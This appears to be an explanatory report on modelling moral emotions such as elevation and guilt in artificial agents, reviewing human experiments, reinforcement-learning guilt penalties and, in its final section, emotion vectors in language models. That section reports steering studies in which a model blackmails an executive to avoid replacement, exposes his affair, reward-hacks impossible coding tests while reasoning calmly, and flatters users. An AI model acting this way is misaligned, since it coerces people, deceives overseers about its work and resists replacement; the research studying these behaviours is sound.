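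In a much larger later project, *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion, is experienced more strongly by those*, Sparks, Fessler and Holbrook (2019) combined 15 of their own studies, with 8,118 participants. Most of the studies compared a Thai advertisement, in which a young man helps a beggar, a street vendor and a stray dog, with a film of a young man performing parkour, a kind of street acrobatics. Parkour is a demanding comparison because it is also impressive and enjoyable, and would normally produce admiration.

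In four of the studies, the researchers recruited people in public places in Los Angeles, paid them in cash and let them donate any of it anonymously to a children's hospital. The average donation was $3.25 after the advertisement and $2.60 after the parkour, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Among online participants, who only imagined donating part of their salary, the difference was 0.47 standard deviations. The advertisement did not detectably make online participants more likely to write unpaid feedback, or make the feedback they wrote more thorough.

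Reported elevation statistically accounted for about 94% of the difference in real donations, while general good mood accounted for 16%. This is the best evidence that elevation does more than cheer people up, but it is indirect, because the experimenters controlled which film people watched but not what they felt. The advertisement also shows the young man winning the gratitude of those he helps, so viewers may have responded to the suggestion that kindness is rewarded.

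### Where the effect is weak or missing

Pohling, Diessner and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Elevation and Economic Games*, tried three kinds of prosocial behaviour with American students. One group watched what was apparently the same Thai advertisement, and the other watched a scene from the comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. After excluding some participants, such as those who gave away all the money, they found:

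| Task | After the advertisement | After the comedy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide an imaginary $100 with a stranger | gave $48 | gave $39 | yes |
| State the lowest offer they would accept out of 100 course points | 23 | 27 | no |
| Volunteer for a difficult, unpaid study | 35% agreed | 45% agreed | no |

The difference in giving was 0.45 standard deviations, but the money was hypothetical. The volunteering result conflicts with Schnall's, since the students who had watched the advertisement were, if anything, less willing to volunteer. Elevation had no clear effect on the middle row, which measures how much unfairness people will tolerate without retaliating. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent made more generous by elevation will also be more forgiving.

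The advertisement increased giving more among students who enjoy effortful thinking and among those who are readily moved by other people's goodness. Neither trait changed how much elevation students reported. A machine could similarly have one setting for how strongly it registers elevation and another for how much elevation affects its choices. But the finding is fragile, because Pohling and colleagues ran 16 such tests on 85 students, and the result for effortful thinking narrowly missed significance when they added back the excluded participants.

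Studies of children are less encouraging. Wang, Zhou and Xun (2025), in *Effects of Moral Elevation on Children’s Implicit and Explicit Prosociality*, showed some children a film about an elderly man who did manual work to support 300 poor students, and showed others a comedy or a landscape film. The children then answered questions such as how many of a classmate's ten heavy books they would carry. Among 99 children, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 92 children, those who had watched the elderly man had stronger automatic associations with helping on a timed test, but such a test does not show whether a child would actually help.

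*Observing prosociality and talent* measured actual helping in 182 younger children in New Zealand. Each child watched one clip of kindness and one of talent, and after each could answer maths questions to earn food for people in need. The children helped no more after the kindness clip than after the talent clip, though an effect of the first clip may have carried over to the second and hidden a difference. They felt warmer and more caring after seeing kindness but more "uplifted" after seeing talent, so asking people whether they feel uplifted is a poor way to detect elevation.

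Repeating the experience may not help either. In an experiment with 227 adults, some watched videos of exceptional kindness over 11 days while others watched nature videos. The kindness videos did not directly increase people's intentions to help or the amount of knowledge they shared with colleagues.

Surveys find a more consistent link, but they can't show what causes it. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?*, asked 264 Chinese students to recall a good deed, rate their elevation and say how long they would spend on an unpaid survey. Elevation correlated with the promised time at 0.22 among men and 0.35 among women. Everyone recalled a good deed, so there was no comparison group, and kind people may both feel more elevation and offer more help.

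Zhang, Bu and Liu (2026), in *Moral elevation and prosocial behavior in college students*, surveyed 1,261 students and found that those who reported more elevation also reported more prosocial behaviour, especially if they scored low on empathy. Gratitude statistically accounted for part of this link. *Does gratitude enhance prosociality?*, a meta-analysis of 91 studies, found a correlation of 0.374 between gratitude and prosocial behaviour, and the correlation was stronger when people could repay a favour. Some of what surveys attribute to elevation may therefore be people returning kindness they have received.

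### Learning from other people's reactions

Balkenius and colleagues have only proposed a design for learning robots, and it deals mostly with harm. But the design includes much of what a machine counterpart to elevation would need.

The design builds on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent stores a value for each action in each situation. The robot would update these values when it sees someone else act, as well as after acting itself. If the recipient reacts badly, the value of the action falls, and if the recipient is pleased, it rises. A simple version of the update is:

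new value = old value + learning rate × (observed reaction − old value)

Suppose C sees A give up 4 units so that B gets 8, and counts B's delight as 1. If C's value for giving starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, the value rises to 0.2 after C sees this once and to 0.36 after C sees it again.

This teaches C that giving pleases people, which is useful but is not elevation. C would learn the same thing if A had lost nothing by giving, or if everyone gave.

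Another part of the design comes closer to elevation. It defines the emotional value of an event as the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. If C expects only one agent in four to give, it expects a benefit of 0.25, so a gift worth 1 has an emotional value of 0.75, which is also C's elevation under the earlier rule. The robot could also attach a value to the agent it has watched, and so treat A as a better source of examples than a stranger.

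Learning by observation works equally well for bad examples. Balkenius and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that learned only from what it saw most often would have the same problem. Weighting examples by the recipient's reaction offers some protection, but only if the recipient can react, which a doll can't.

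### Three ways to represent elevation

Elevation could change what C values, whom it copies or what it believes about others. Each option has some support from research on people.

**A higher weight on other people's welfare.** Suppose C is now in A's position, but has promised nothing. C's utility is:

utility = own payoff + weight × B's payoff

C's utility is 10 if C keeps everything and 6 + 8 × the weight if C gives, so C gives if the weight is above 0.5.

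| | Weight on B's payoff | Utility of keeping | Utility of giving | C's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing A give | 0.4 | 10 | 9.2 | keep |
| After seeing A give | 0.6 | 10 | 10.8 | give |

The rise of 0.2 is only an illustration. It changes C's choice because C was already close to giving. An agent that started at 0.2 would rise to 0.4 and still keep everything.

This representation fits the experiments best. Schnall's participants saw musicians thank their teachers and then did maths problems for a researcher, and the people in Los Angeles saw a man help a street vendor and then gave money to a hospital. Both groups helped someone who had no part in the film, and they helped in a different way from the one they had watched.

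The rise should also fade. If it loses a fifth of its strength each round, C's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.56, 0.528, 0.502 and then 0.482, so C would give four times and then stop. Nobody knows how closely this matches the way elevation fades in people, because most of the experiments measured behaviour within minutes of the film. Wang and colleagues cite research reporting 37% more volunteering three months later, but the 11-day experiment found no direct effect even while people were still watching the videos.

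**A greater readiness to imitate.** Elevation might instead make C more likely to copy A. *Neural Basis of Moral Elevation Demonstrated through Inter-Subject Synchronization of Cortical Activity* describes elevation as making people want to emulate the virtuous person. However, in Algoe and Haidt's comparison, wanting to be like the other person was more typical of admiration for skill than of elevation. Simple copying also can't explain why people who watched musicians agreed to do maths.

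C would do better to copy A's aim than A's action. Balkenius and colleagues suggest that a robot store pairs of actions and outcomes, which it can search in either direction. After seeing that A's gift left B better off, C could search for an action of its own that would do the same for someone else. If its next partner had plenty of units but needed information, C would provide the information. If C copied only the action, it would hand over 4 units that the partner did not need.

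**Elevation may increase trust in strangers.** Schnall's participants rated their optimism about humanity at 7.5 out of 9 after watching the musicians and 5.0 after the documentary. Sparks and colleagues argue that elevation evolved to make people more generous when there are signs that others will cooperate too. In support, they found that people who already expected others to behave well felt more elevation at the Thai advertisement (a correlation of 0.22, compared with only 0.08 for the parkour film). Trust may therefore increase elevation, but these correlations don't show that elevation increases trust.

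Trust would not change C's gift, because C gets nothing back from B whatever B is like. Trust matters when C's payoff depends on what its partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with a guilt weight of 2.5 cooperates if it thinks its partner has more than a two-thirds chance of cooperating. If C had that guilt weight and elevation raised its estimate of this chance from 60% to 70%, C would switch from defecting to cooperating.

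But one good deed is weak evidence about everybody else. If C's 60% came from seeing six of ten strangers cooperate, seeing an eleventh cooperate would raise it only to 7/11, or 64%, which is not enough to change C's choice. The rest of the rise to 70% would be wishful thinking, and defectors would benefit from it. C's beliefs should follow the evidence. Elevation can instead increase the weight C gives to other people's welfare, which does not distort those beliefs.

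### Staged generosity and bad causes

An agent that becomes more generous after seeing generosity gives others a reason to stage generous acts. Sparks and colleagues note that an apparent act of kindness may be bait for later exploitation. Suppose A and B secretly share their units. A gives up 4 in front of C, and B receives 8. C's weight rises to 0.6, so C gives up 4 of its own and B receives another 8. The pair lost nothing by A's apparent sacrifice, and their total has risen from 10 units to 22.

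People are not well protected against this. The film that raised donations in Los Angeles was an advertisement, with an actor playing the kind young man. Viewers presumably knew that, and they gave more of their own money anyway. The donations went to a children's hospital, so no harm was done, but a fraudulent charity could show the same film before asking for money.

C could protect itself by subtracting whatever A gets back, directly or through a partner, before it counts the gift as a sacrifice. The rule that multiplies benefit by unusualness would need an added term for what the giver gives up. Pohling and colleagues describe research in which readers of a story about a helper who had made a great effort donated more than readers of a story about an easier good deed, though they reported no more elevation. C should also choose whom to help by need, because A and B would gain much less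 from the performance if it made C generous towards everyone but not towards them in particular.

Sincere sacrifice can serve a bad cause. A member of a fraud ring might go to prison rather than name the others. His loyalty is unusual, requires great sacrifice and benefits his friends, so a program that considered only those things would register strong elevation. It might then become more likely to protect wrongdoers. Human elevation only partly avoids this problem. In the research that Pohling and colleagues review, readers felt less elevation when the person being helped had a bad character, but good consequences could still increase it.

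A program should therefore count the effects on everyone, including people outside the scene. Suppose A gave up 4 units to give B 8, but had stolen those 4 from agent D. C then has grounds for indignation on D's behalf and none for elevation. The program also needs to check whether an act broke a norm before measuring how impressive it was.

### Why elevation has no obvious stopping point

Guilt can end when the wrongdoer repays the victim, and indignation can end when the wrongdoer loses what they gained. Elevation has no such limit, because C owes nobody anything after seeing A's gift, so making a gift of its own gives C no reason to stop. With a weight of 0.6, C would give up 4 units, then another 4 if it had the chance, and end with 2.

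Repeated examples make the problem worse. Suppose C sees one admirable act each round, each act adds 0.2 to its weight, and the total increase loses a fifth of its strength between rounds. The increase then climbs towards 1, where the loss each round equals the 0.2 gained. C's weight approaches 1.4, so it values B's units more than its own. It would give up 4 units to provide B with 3, since 1.4 × 3 = 4.2, even though this leaves the two of them with less in total. Several such agents could also keep prompting one another to give.

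Growing familiarity would slow this down. Once nine agents in ten give, a gift worth 1 is no longer unusual, so it produces an elevation of only 0.1. Capping the weight at 1 is more reliable, because C then never gives up more than the recipient gains. But in the running example, where each unit doubles on its way to B, a cap alone would not stop C from giving away nearly everything it has.

Elevation does not itself limit how much a person helps. Many of Schnall's elevated participants stayed well beyond the hour they had signed up for, and presumably stopped because they got tired or had somewhere else to be. A program does not get tired, and it is often spending someone else's money. A shopping assistant that reads about a generous donor could suggest a donation to its user, but it should not make one without permission. If an agent has its own resources, the designer has to set a budget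 in advance.

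## Setting the strength of an emotion in agents that learn

A designer has to choose the guilt weights, rates of decay and budgets. When an agent decides by a fixed formula, the designer can calculate what each guilt weight will make it do. A reinforcement learner is harder to predict, because it learns to avoid a guilt penalty by trial and error and may settle on a way that nobody wanted. The agent behaves as it did before if the weight is too low, and may stop doing anything useful if the weight is too high.

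A guilt penalty is meant to change the agent's best strategy, unlike some kinds of reward shaping, which speed up learning without changing it. A badly chosen weight on the penalty therefore affects what the agent ends up doing as well as how fast it learns.

### Guilt and envy among apple-pickers

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained groups of five agents in two simple video games where eating an apple earns a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills the water supply. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best if it eats while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped of all its apples never grows back. In both games an agent can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

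The agents' rewards included Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being ahead of others and for being behind them. Hughes and colleagues treat the first as a crude model of guilt and the second as a crude model of envy. Agents in a video game receive rewards at different times, so they compared running totals in which rewards counted for less as they aged.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (penalty for being ahead) | large benefit, with two of the five agents cleaning regularly | small benefit |
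| Envy (penalty for being behind) | no benefit | large benefit, even with one envious agent in five, but heavy losses to fines |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. In Harvest, agents have to leave apples alone, and guilt was a less reliable guide to when to do so. Envious agents helped in Harvest by fining those who took too much.

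The timing of the penalty also mattered. Overeating brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, and learning agents have trouble connecting the two. A prompt penalty avoids this problem. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Penalties for inequality have the same flaw in models of guilt as in models of indignation. An agent that happens to start beside a full tree is penalized even though it has wronged nobody, while an agent that strips a patch bare avoids the penalty if everyone else is richer. The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and they solved Cleanup only when they made up a large share of the group.

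Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. Even the small guilt weight adds up, because an agent is penalised at every step while it stays ahead. Suppose the running totals lose 5% per step and an agent eats one apple more than everyone else. Its penalties are 0.05, then 0.0475, then about 0.045, and eventually total 1, which cancels the value of the apple. With a weight of 0.1, they would total twice the apple's value. A guilt weight therefore can't be carried over from one formula to another.

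### What later researchers found

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested this kind of agent with a different learning algorithm. In its version of Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating altogether, because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In its seven-agent harvest game, the agents almost stopped harvesting or kept fining one another, and the group's total score averaged −1,935.

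The agents had more success in Cleanup when each also estimated what the others would earn in future. They then divided the eating and cleaning almost equally. But when they could see only the part of the map around them, adding these estimates ruined their cooperation.

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) instead used Battigalli and Dufwenberg's simple guilt as the penalty.

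In one of their games, two hunters get 40 each if they hunt a stag together and 20 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 30. Without guilt, the hunters can settle on either stags or hares. With enough guilt, only hunting the stag together is stable, but how much is enough depends on what the partner expects:

| Payoff the partner expects | Guilt weight needed |
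|---|---|
| 30 or more | above 2 |
| 25 | above 4 |
| 21 | above 20 |
| 20 or less | no weight is enough |

Nguyen and colleagues set the weight at 200, which is enough even for a partner who expects just over 20. An agent with this weight will hunt the stag even when its partner hunts hares, and will get 0 while the partner gets 30.

Penalties for being ahead can also fall on the wrong agent when agents start from unequal positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first-time offender cooperates and the repeat offender defects, the first-time offender gets 3 years and the repeat offender gets 5. The first-time offender is ahead, so he receives the guilt penalty even though the other prisoner exploited him.

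Demir and colleagues would instead place each result within that prisoner's own range, from 0 for the worst possible sentence to 1 for the best. The exploited prisoner then scores 0 and the defector scores 1, so the penalty falls on the defector. In longer games, the range runs from the agent's worst result so far to its best. A drawback is that an agent that has never done well may seem content with very little.

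Hughes and colleagues' agents are still a common point of comparison, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines altruism with a preference for fairness.

### A guilt weight taken from happiness ratings

Most of these researchers chose their weights by hand or by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure a weight in people. They used the happiness ratings, from 0 to 100, that 40 people gave in the SoDec lottery experiment. They call the result "neurally calibrated" because brain scans had linked the guilt effect to the insula, but they calculated the weight only from the choices, outcomes and ratings.

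Their regression predicts how much a person's happiness changed between two ratings:

change in happiness = constant + sum of (effect of each outcome type × number of such outcomes) + personal constant + error

The personal constant allows for differences between participants. The guilt weight is the difference between two of the estimated effects:

guilt weight = effect of partner's low payout when the partner chose − effect of partner's low payout when the participant chose

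Mehta and Shah obtained a weight of 1.118. In a hypothetical example, if a partner's low payout reduced happiness by 2 points when the partner had chosen and by 3.118 points when the participant had chosen, the weight would be −2 − (−3.118) = 1.118.

They then trained pairs of agents on similar lotteries. The agents took turns choosing over 20 rounds, and each had a separate draw, as in the original experiment. The chooser's reward was:

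reward = (own payoff − guilt weight × partner's shortfall) / 30

The shortfall is how far the partner's payout falls below the lottery's average, and it is zero after a safe choice. Dividing by 30 only changes the scale.

Consider a lottery that pays 33 or 3, for an average of 18 and a half-spread of 15. Half the time the partner gets 3, which is 15 short, so the expected penalty before scaling is 15 × the weight / 2. Mehta and Shah compared four weights:

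| Guilt weight | Origin | Expected penalty | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | selfish agent | 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | arbitrary constant | 3.75 | 0.150 |
| 1 | full shortfall | 7.5 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | happiness ratings | 8.4 | 0.459 |
| (People) | | | 0.484 |

If the safe option pays 10, the lottery pays 8 more on average. An agent with a weight of 1 values the lottery at 18 − 7.5 = 10.5, so it chooses the lottery. With a weight of 1.118, the agent values the lottery at only 9.6 and chooses the safe option. With this half-spread, the two weights lead to different choices only when the lottery's average advantage is between 7.5 and 8.4.

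No round affects the next, and the agent that isn't choosing doesn't influence the result, so the best strategy is to take the lottery whenever its advantage exceeds the expected penalty. An engineer could calculate the ideal share of safe choices for any weight without training an agent, then use the answer to check whether training had worked.

### Does the human weight explain the match?

Mehta and Shah conclude that a weight measured in people makes agents choose more like people than hand-picked weights do. But their estimate of that weight, 1.118, is extremely imprecise, with a standard error of 7.39 and a 95% interval from about −13 to 16. An agent with a weight of −13 would be rewarded for its partner's bad luck, while a weight of 16 would raise the expected penalty in the example to 120, and the agent would hardly ever gamble. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not statistically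 significant (one-sided p = 0.44) and treat 1.118 as a starting estimate, but an estimate this imprecise gives no reason to prefer 1.118 to 1, or even to 0.

The evidence for the guilt effect itself is stronger. Gädeke and colleagues, who collected the data, standardised each person's ratings and analysed only those that followed lotteries. They found that responsibility changed how a partner's outcome affected happiness (p = 0.0045). The size of the effect in the units that Mehta and Shah need remains unclear.

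Those units are also a problem because the regression measures happiness points per bad outcome, whatever the sum involved, while the reward formula multiplies the weight by an amount of money. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.1118 and an expected penalty of 0.84 in the example.

A ratio would avoid this. If people's happiness fell by 1 point when they caused a partner to lose 15 cents, and by 3 points when they lost 15 cents themselves, the weight would be one third on any scale. Gädeke and colleagues found that people's happiness depended more on their own surprises than on their partner's, so a weight calculated this way would probably be below 1.

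The close match with people is also less impressive than it looks. The agents played safe more often with each increase in the weight, and people played safe more often than any of the agents. The largest of the four weights therefore had to come closest, however it was chosen. If the trend between 1 and 1.118 continued, agents with a weight of about 1.17 would play safe as often as people.

Mehta and Shah express the match as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.0012 for the calibrated agents and 0.0153 with a weight of 1, about 13 times as large. With only two options, the divergence depends entirely on the share of safe choices, so it adds no evidence beyond that share. An agent that tossed a coin every round would play safe half the time and have a divergence of about 0.0005. It would match human choices more closely than the calibrated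 agents by this measure, even though it would have no guilt and ignore the stakes.

The human figure may not reflect guilt either. In the scanner study that supplied the data, people took the lottery about as often when choosing only for themselves as when choosing for a partner too (p = 0.82 for the difference). Many people dislike risk even when nobody else is involved, but Mehta and Shah's selfish agents are not risk-averse, which could explain why they gambled so much more than people did. The guilt penalty grows with the spread of the lottery, so it can make up for the agents' lack of risk aversion.

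The two explanations predict different behaviour when an agent chooses only for itself. With no partner to let down, a calibrated agent should play safe only about 10% of the time, as a selfish agent does, but people showed no such drop in safe play.

The agents also faced different choices from the people. When a participant could win money, they might choose between a safe 20 cents and a lottery that paid either nothing or between 34 cents and €1. Mehta and Shah drew the safe sums and the lottery averages separately, so the two were no longer linked, and took the spreads from a distribution of their own. Because the lotteries differed, the agents and the people could easily have made similar shares of safe choices by coincidence.

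Finally, Mehta and Shah did only one training run for each weight. Agents trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, can end up behaving differently. Testing each trained pair in 1,000 episodes shows how much that pair's behaviour varied between episodes, but not whether a second pair trained with the same weight would have behaved the same way.

### A sounder procedure

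Mohamed and colleagues set a better example. They chose settings using three seeds, then kept those settings fixed while training new agents from eight other seeds. They reported 95% intervals across those eight runs.

In a game called Escape Room, some agents must each take a penalty of 1 to open a door so that others can leave and earn 10. One kind of agent received a low weight on other agents' outcomes because that had been enough in the first three runs. But in the eight new runs, these agents reached only about half the best possible score.

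For the lotteries, the procedure would start with a sweep of weights, perhaps from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, with several seeds for each. If many weights match people equally well, the happiness ratings have added little. The researchers should also train agents at both ends of the human estimate's interval to see how its uncertainty affects the result. With an interval from −13 to 16, those agents would behave in opposite ways, making it clear that the data had not determined the weight.

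The sweep also needs control agents that have no guilt but are averse to risk in their own payoff. If they match people as well as the guilty agents do, guilt is not needed to explain the match. In Mohamed and colleagues' harvest game, similar controls, which ignored everyone else and only rescaled their own rewards, did best on a measure that combines total output with fairness.

Researchers should then test the fitted weight on people and tasks that were not used to choose it. They could estimate it from half the participants and predict the other half's choices in each lottery. They could also have the same agents choose for themselves alone, or play a different game in which one player can let another down. If the weight works only in the lotteries used to select it, it is tuned to those lotteries and does not measure human guilt.

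### Deciding what the weight is for

None of this settles whether an agent should behave like people in the first place. Mehta and Shah's own results depend heavily on the goal:

| Guilt weight | Welfare (higher is better) | Inequality (lower is better) | Divergence from people (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 2.55 | 0.4717 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 2.20 | 0.3097 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 1.78 | 0.0153 |
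| 1.118 | 18.4 | 1.55 | 0.0012 |

Welfare is the sum of the two agents' returns, and inequality is the gap between them. Selfish agents rank first on welfare and last on the other two measures, while the calibrated agents rank last on welfare and first on the other two.

The weights that made payoffs more equal also made agents more like people, but only because none of the weights tested made agents more cautious than people. A safe choice gives both agents the same payoff, so a much higher weight would keep reducing inequality. But once agents played safe more often than people do (48.4% of the time), they would become less like people.

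The welfare ranking also depends on what counts as welfare. The figures appear to include the guilt penalties, which are not money anybody lost. Adding the average penalties back gives 22.7, 22.5, 23.2 and 21.3. The calibrated agents still come last, but the other three are too close to rank from one training run each.

Mohamed and colleagues found a similar conflict in Cleanup. Their most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group that shared the work collected about 12% fewer apples but scored 270 on Nash welfare, against 70 for the most productive group. Nash welfare is a kind of average that falls towards zero if anyone is left with nothing. A designer who looked only at the total number of apples would have picked the less equal group.

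If the aim is cooperation, the designer can sometimes calculate the weight from the game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets agents exchange part of their rewards and finds the largest share they can keep while preferring to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that keeps a share s gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5s from exploiting a cooperator. If s is below 0.6, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, and it would also cooperate with a defector. A share of 0.6 corresponds to the weight of two-thirds on the partner's payoff found earlier for the same game.

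*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) reports that dilemmas which look alike can require agents to share very different amounts of reward, and that large groups must sometimes share almost all of it. This is another reason to doubt that one number measured in a lottery experiment would suit agents in general.

Human likeness is a sensible target for simulated people, such as those a researcher might use to predict how the public will respond to a new insurance scheme, but a poor one for a program that invests on someone's behalf. In the earlier example, an agent that refuses the lottery gives its partner 10 instead of an average of 18. Some clients would want that security and others would not, so it would be better to ask the client than to rely on the average caution of 40 people recruited in Bonn.

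## Emotion concepts inside language models

In most of the agents described so far, a designer decided what would count as guilt or anger and how much it would affect decisions. A language model may contain counterparts to emotions that nobody designed. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, whose emotions affect what they write. A man who has wronged his sister writes her a different letter from a man who thinks she wronged him. A model that represents guilt and resentment will predict both letters better than one that doesn't.

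Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains in two steps why a language model may show emotional patterns of behaviour. The model first learns patterns of human behaviour, including emotional ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then trains it to play a character, a helpful assistant. Developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with the patterns it has already learned.

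On this account, it would be surprising if a model had no representation of guilt, because predicting novels and letters of apology requires one. It is harder to tell whether such representations affect what the model does when it acts as the assistant.

### Finding a direction for an emotion

Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each emotion and removed components that also appear in emotionally neutral text. This produced an emotion vector for each word, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the emotion concept.

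Suppose a model had only two internal numbers instead of thousands. In stories about guilt they average 5 and 4, and in other stories they average 1 and 2, so the difference is (4, 2). If the second number varies just as much in invoices and bus timetables, it probably has little to do with guilt. Setting it to zero in the difference gives a guilt vector of (4, 0).

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it runs. If the two numbers are (2, 3), adding half the guilt vector changes them to (4, 3). The prompt stays the same, so any change in the model's answer comes from the change in its activations.

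Anthropic tested its emotion vectors on situations that imply an emotion without naming it, because vectors made from stories might only detect emotional words. In one situation, a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Only the number in the prompt changed, so the vectors must have responded to what the dose meant.

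Research suggests that emotion vectors also occur in models other than Claude and apply to images as well as text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studied models that read both text and images. In one of them, steering with emotion vectors changed which emotion the model named in 47% of test images on average, but changed its answer about gender in only 2%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Vectors made from text also worked in place of vectors made from images.

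Those results concern how a model recognises emotions in others. A model could recognise guilt in a photograph perfectly without anything like guilt affecting its own decisions, so experiments that steer a model while it makes a choice are more relevant.

### What steering changed

In one experiment, Anthropic gave the model pairs of activities and asked which it preferred. The 64 activities ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering also changed its preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

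This is roughly what an emotional term in a utility formula does. But the vector may also have changed how the model understood the activity. A person in a hostile mood might turn down a neighbour's request for help because helping seems less attractive, or because the request sounds like a trick.

In another experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does this.

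A third experiment used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on ordinary lists, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

| Change to the activations | Effect on behaviour |
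|---|---|
| More "desperate" | more blackmail and more reward hacking |
| More "calm" | less of both |
| Less "calm" | extreme replies about blackmail, and reward hacking with emotional outbursts |
| Moderately more "anger" | more blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | the model reveals the affair to the whole company |
| Less "nervous" | more blackmail |

In the last row, nervousness seems to have held the model back, much as anticipated guilt holds back an agent with a guilt weight. An engineer who tried to make a model safer by suppressing every negative emotion vector could therefore remove a restraint along with the distress.

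A polite tone is poor evidence of good conduct. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking about as much as reducing "calm" did, but sometimes the text showed no emotion, and the model's written reasoning looked composed and methodical while it cheated.

Anthropic's study also examined sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *The geometry of yes*, vectors for pleasant emotions such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" were associated with more sycophancy, and suppressing them reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Strengthening "calm" therefore reduces blackmail but may increase sycophancy, so a designer who strengthens a vector to fix one fault has to test for others.

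### Guilt, anger and elevation among the vectors

Anthropic's summary reports steering results for desperation, calm, anger, nervousness and general pleasantness. It does not report how the vectors for "guilty", "outraged" or "inspired" affect the model's behavior, so it gives no direct evidence that a model makes amends when its "guilty" vector is more active.

In the reward-hacking example, activity in the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. This is the opposite of guilt, which in a person with a conscience would rise at about that point and create a new pressure to admit what they had done.

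An engineer could test whether a "guilty" vector functions like guilt by steering a model with it just after the model has cheated. If it does, the model should be more likely to tell the user about the shortcut and offer a real solution. If the model just apologises more, the vector affects only its style. The test would also need a "sad" vector and a random vector as controls, because any strong disturbance might interrupt a plan to conceal the cheat.

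There is more evidence for anger. In one case, a user asked the model to help increase engagement among young, lower-income users with "high-spending behavior". The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning as it identified the request as harmful. The potential harm was to third parties rather than to the model, so the case resembles indignation more than personal anger. However, this is a single example, and it does not show that the vector influenced the reply.

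The blackmail experiment is less encouraging about anger as a basis for sanctions. A moderate increase in anger made the model more likely to threaten the executive, but a large one made it expose his affair, giving up its leverage. A sanction that should grow gradually with the offence can't depend on anger, because the larger increase produced a different, irreversible act. The affair was also not a wrong against the assistant or anyone it was protecting.

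Steering a model strongly toward anger can also stop it from functioning. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along a line between joy and anger, and three raters who did not know how each text had been steered agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones broke down into garbled profanity. An engineer should check that a steered model can still do simple arithmetic before treating its choice of penalty as a decision.

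### A debt that outlasts the passage

Anthropic found that emotion vectors are mostly "local". They represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce, not a lasting state of the assistant. If the model writes a story about a frightened sailor, the vectors represent the sailor's fear, and may return to representing the assistant's emotions when the story ends. In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" vector was active first when the model processed the executive's pleading emails, and later when it reasoned about its own position.

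Using a "guilty" vector as a model's conscience has two problems. A high reading may reflect someone else's guilt, such as that of a character in a story or a user confessing to a lie. The model may also still have something to repair when the reading is low.

Suppose agent A, now a language model, has kept the 8 units it told B to expect. When B complains, the "guilty" vector may be active while A writes an apology. A's next task is to summarise a report on fisheries, and the vector is no longer active, even though B is still 8 units short. An emotion that tracks the current passage ends when the subject changes, although guilt should last until the wrongdoer repairs the harm.

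The text of the conversation can partly make up for this, since A's admission that it owes B 8 units can influence a later answer. But everything else in the text can influence that answer too, and the admission disappears if A starts a new conversation or the program shortens the old one to save space.

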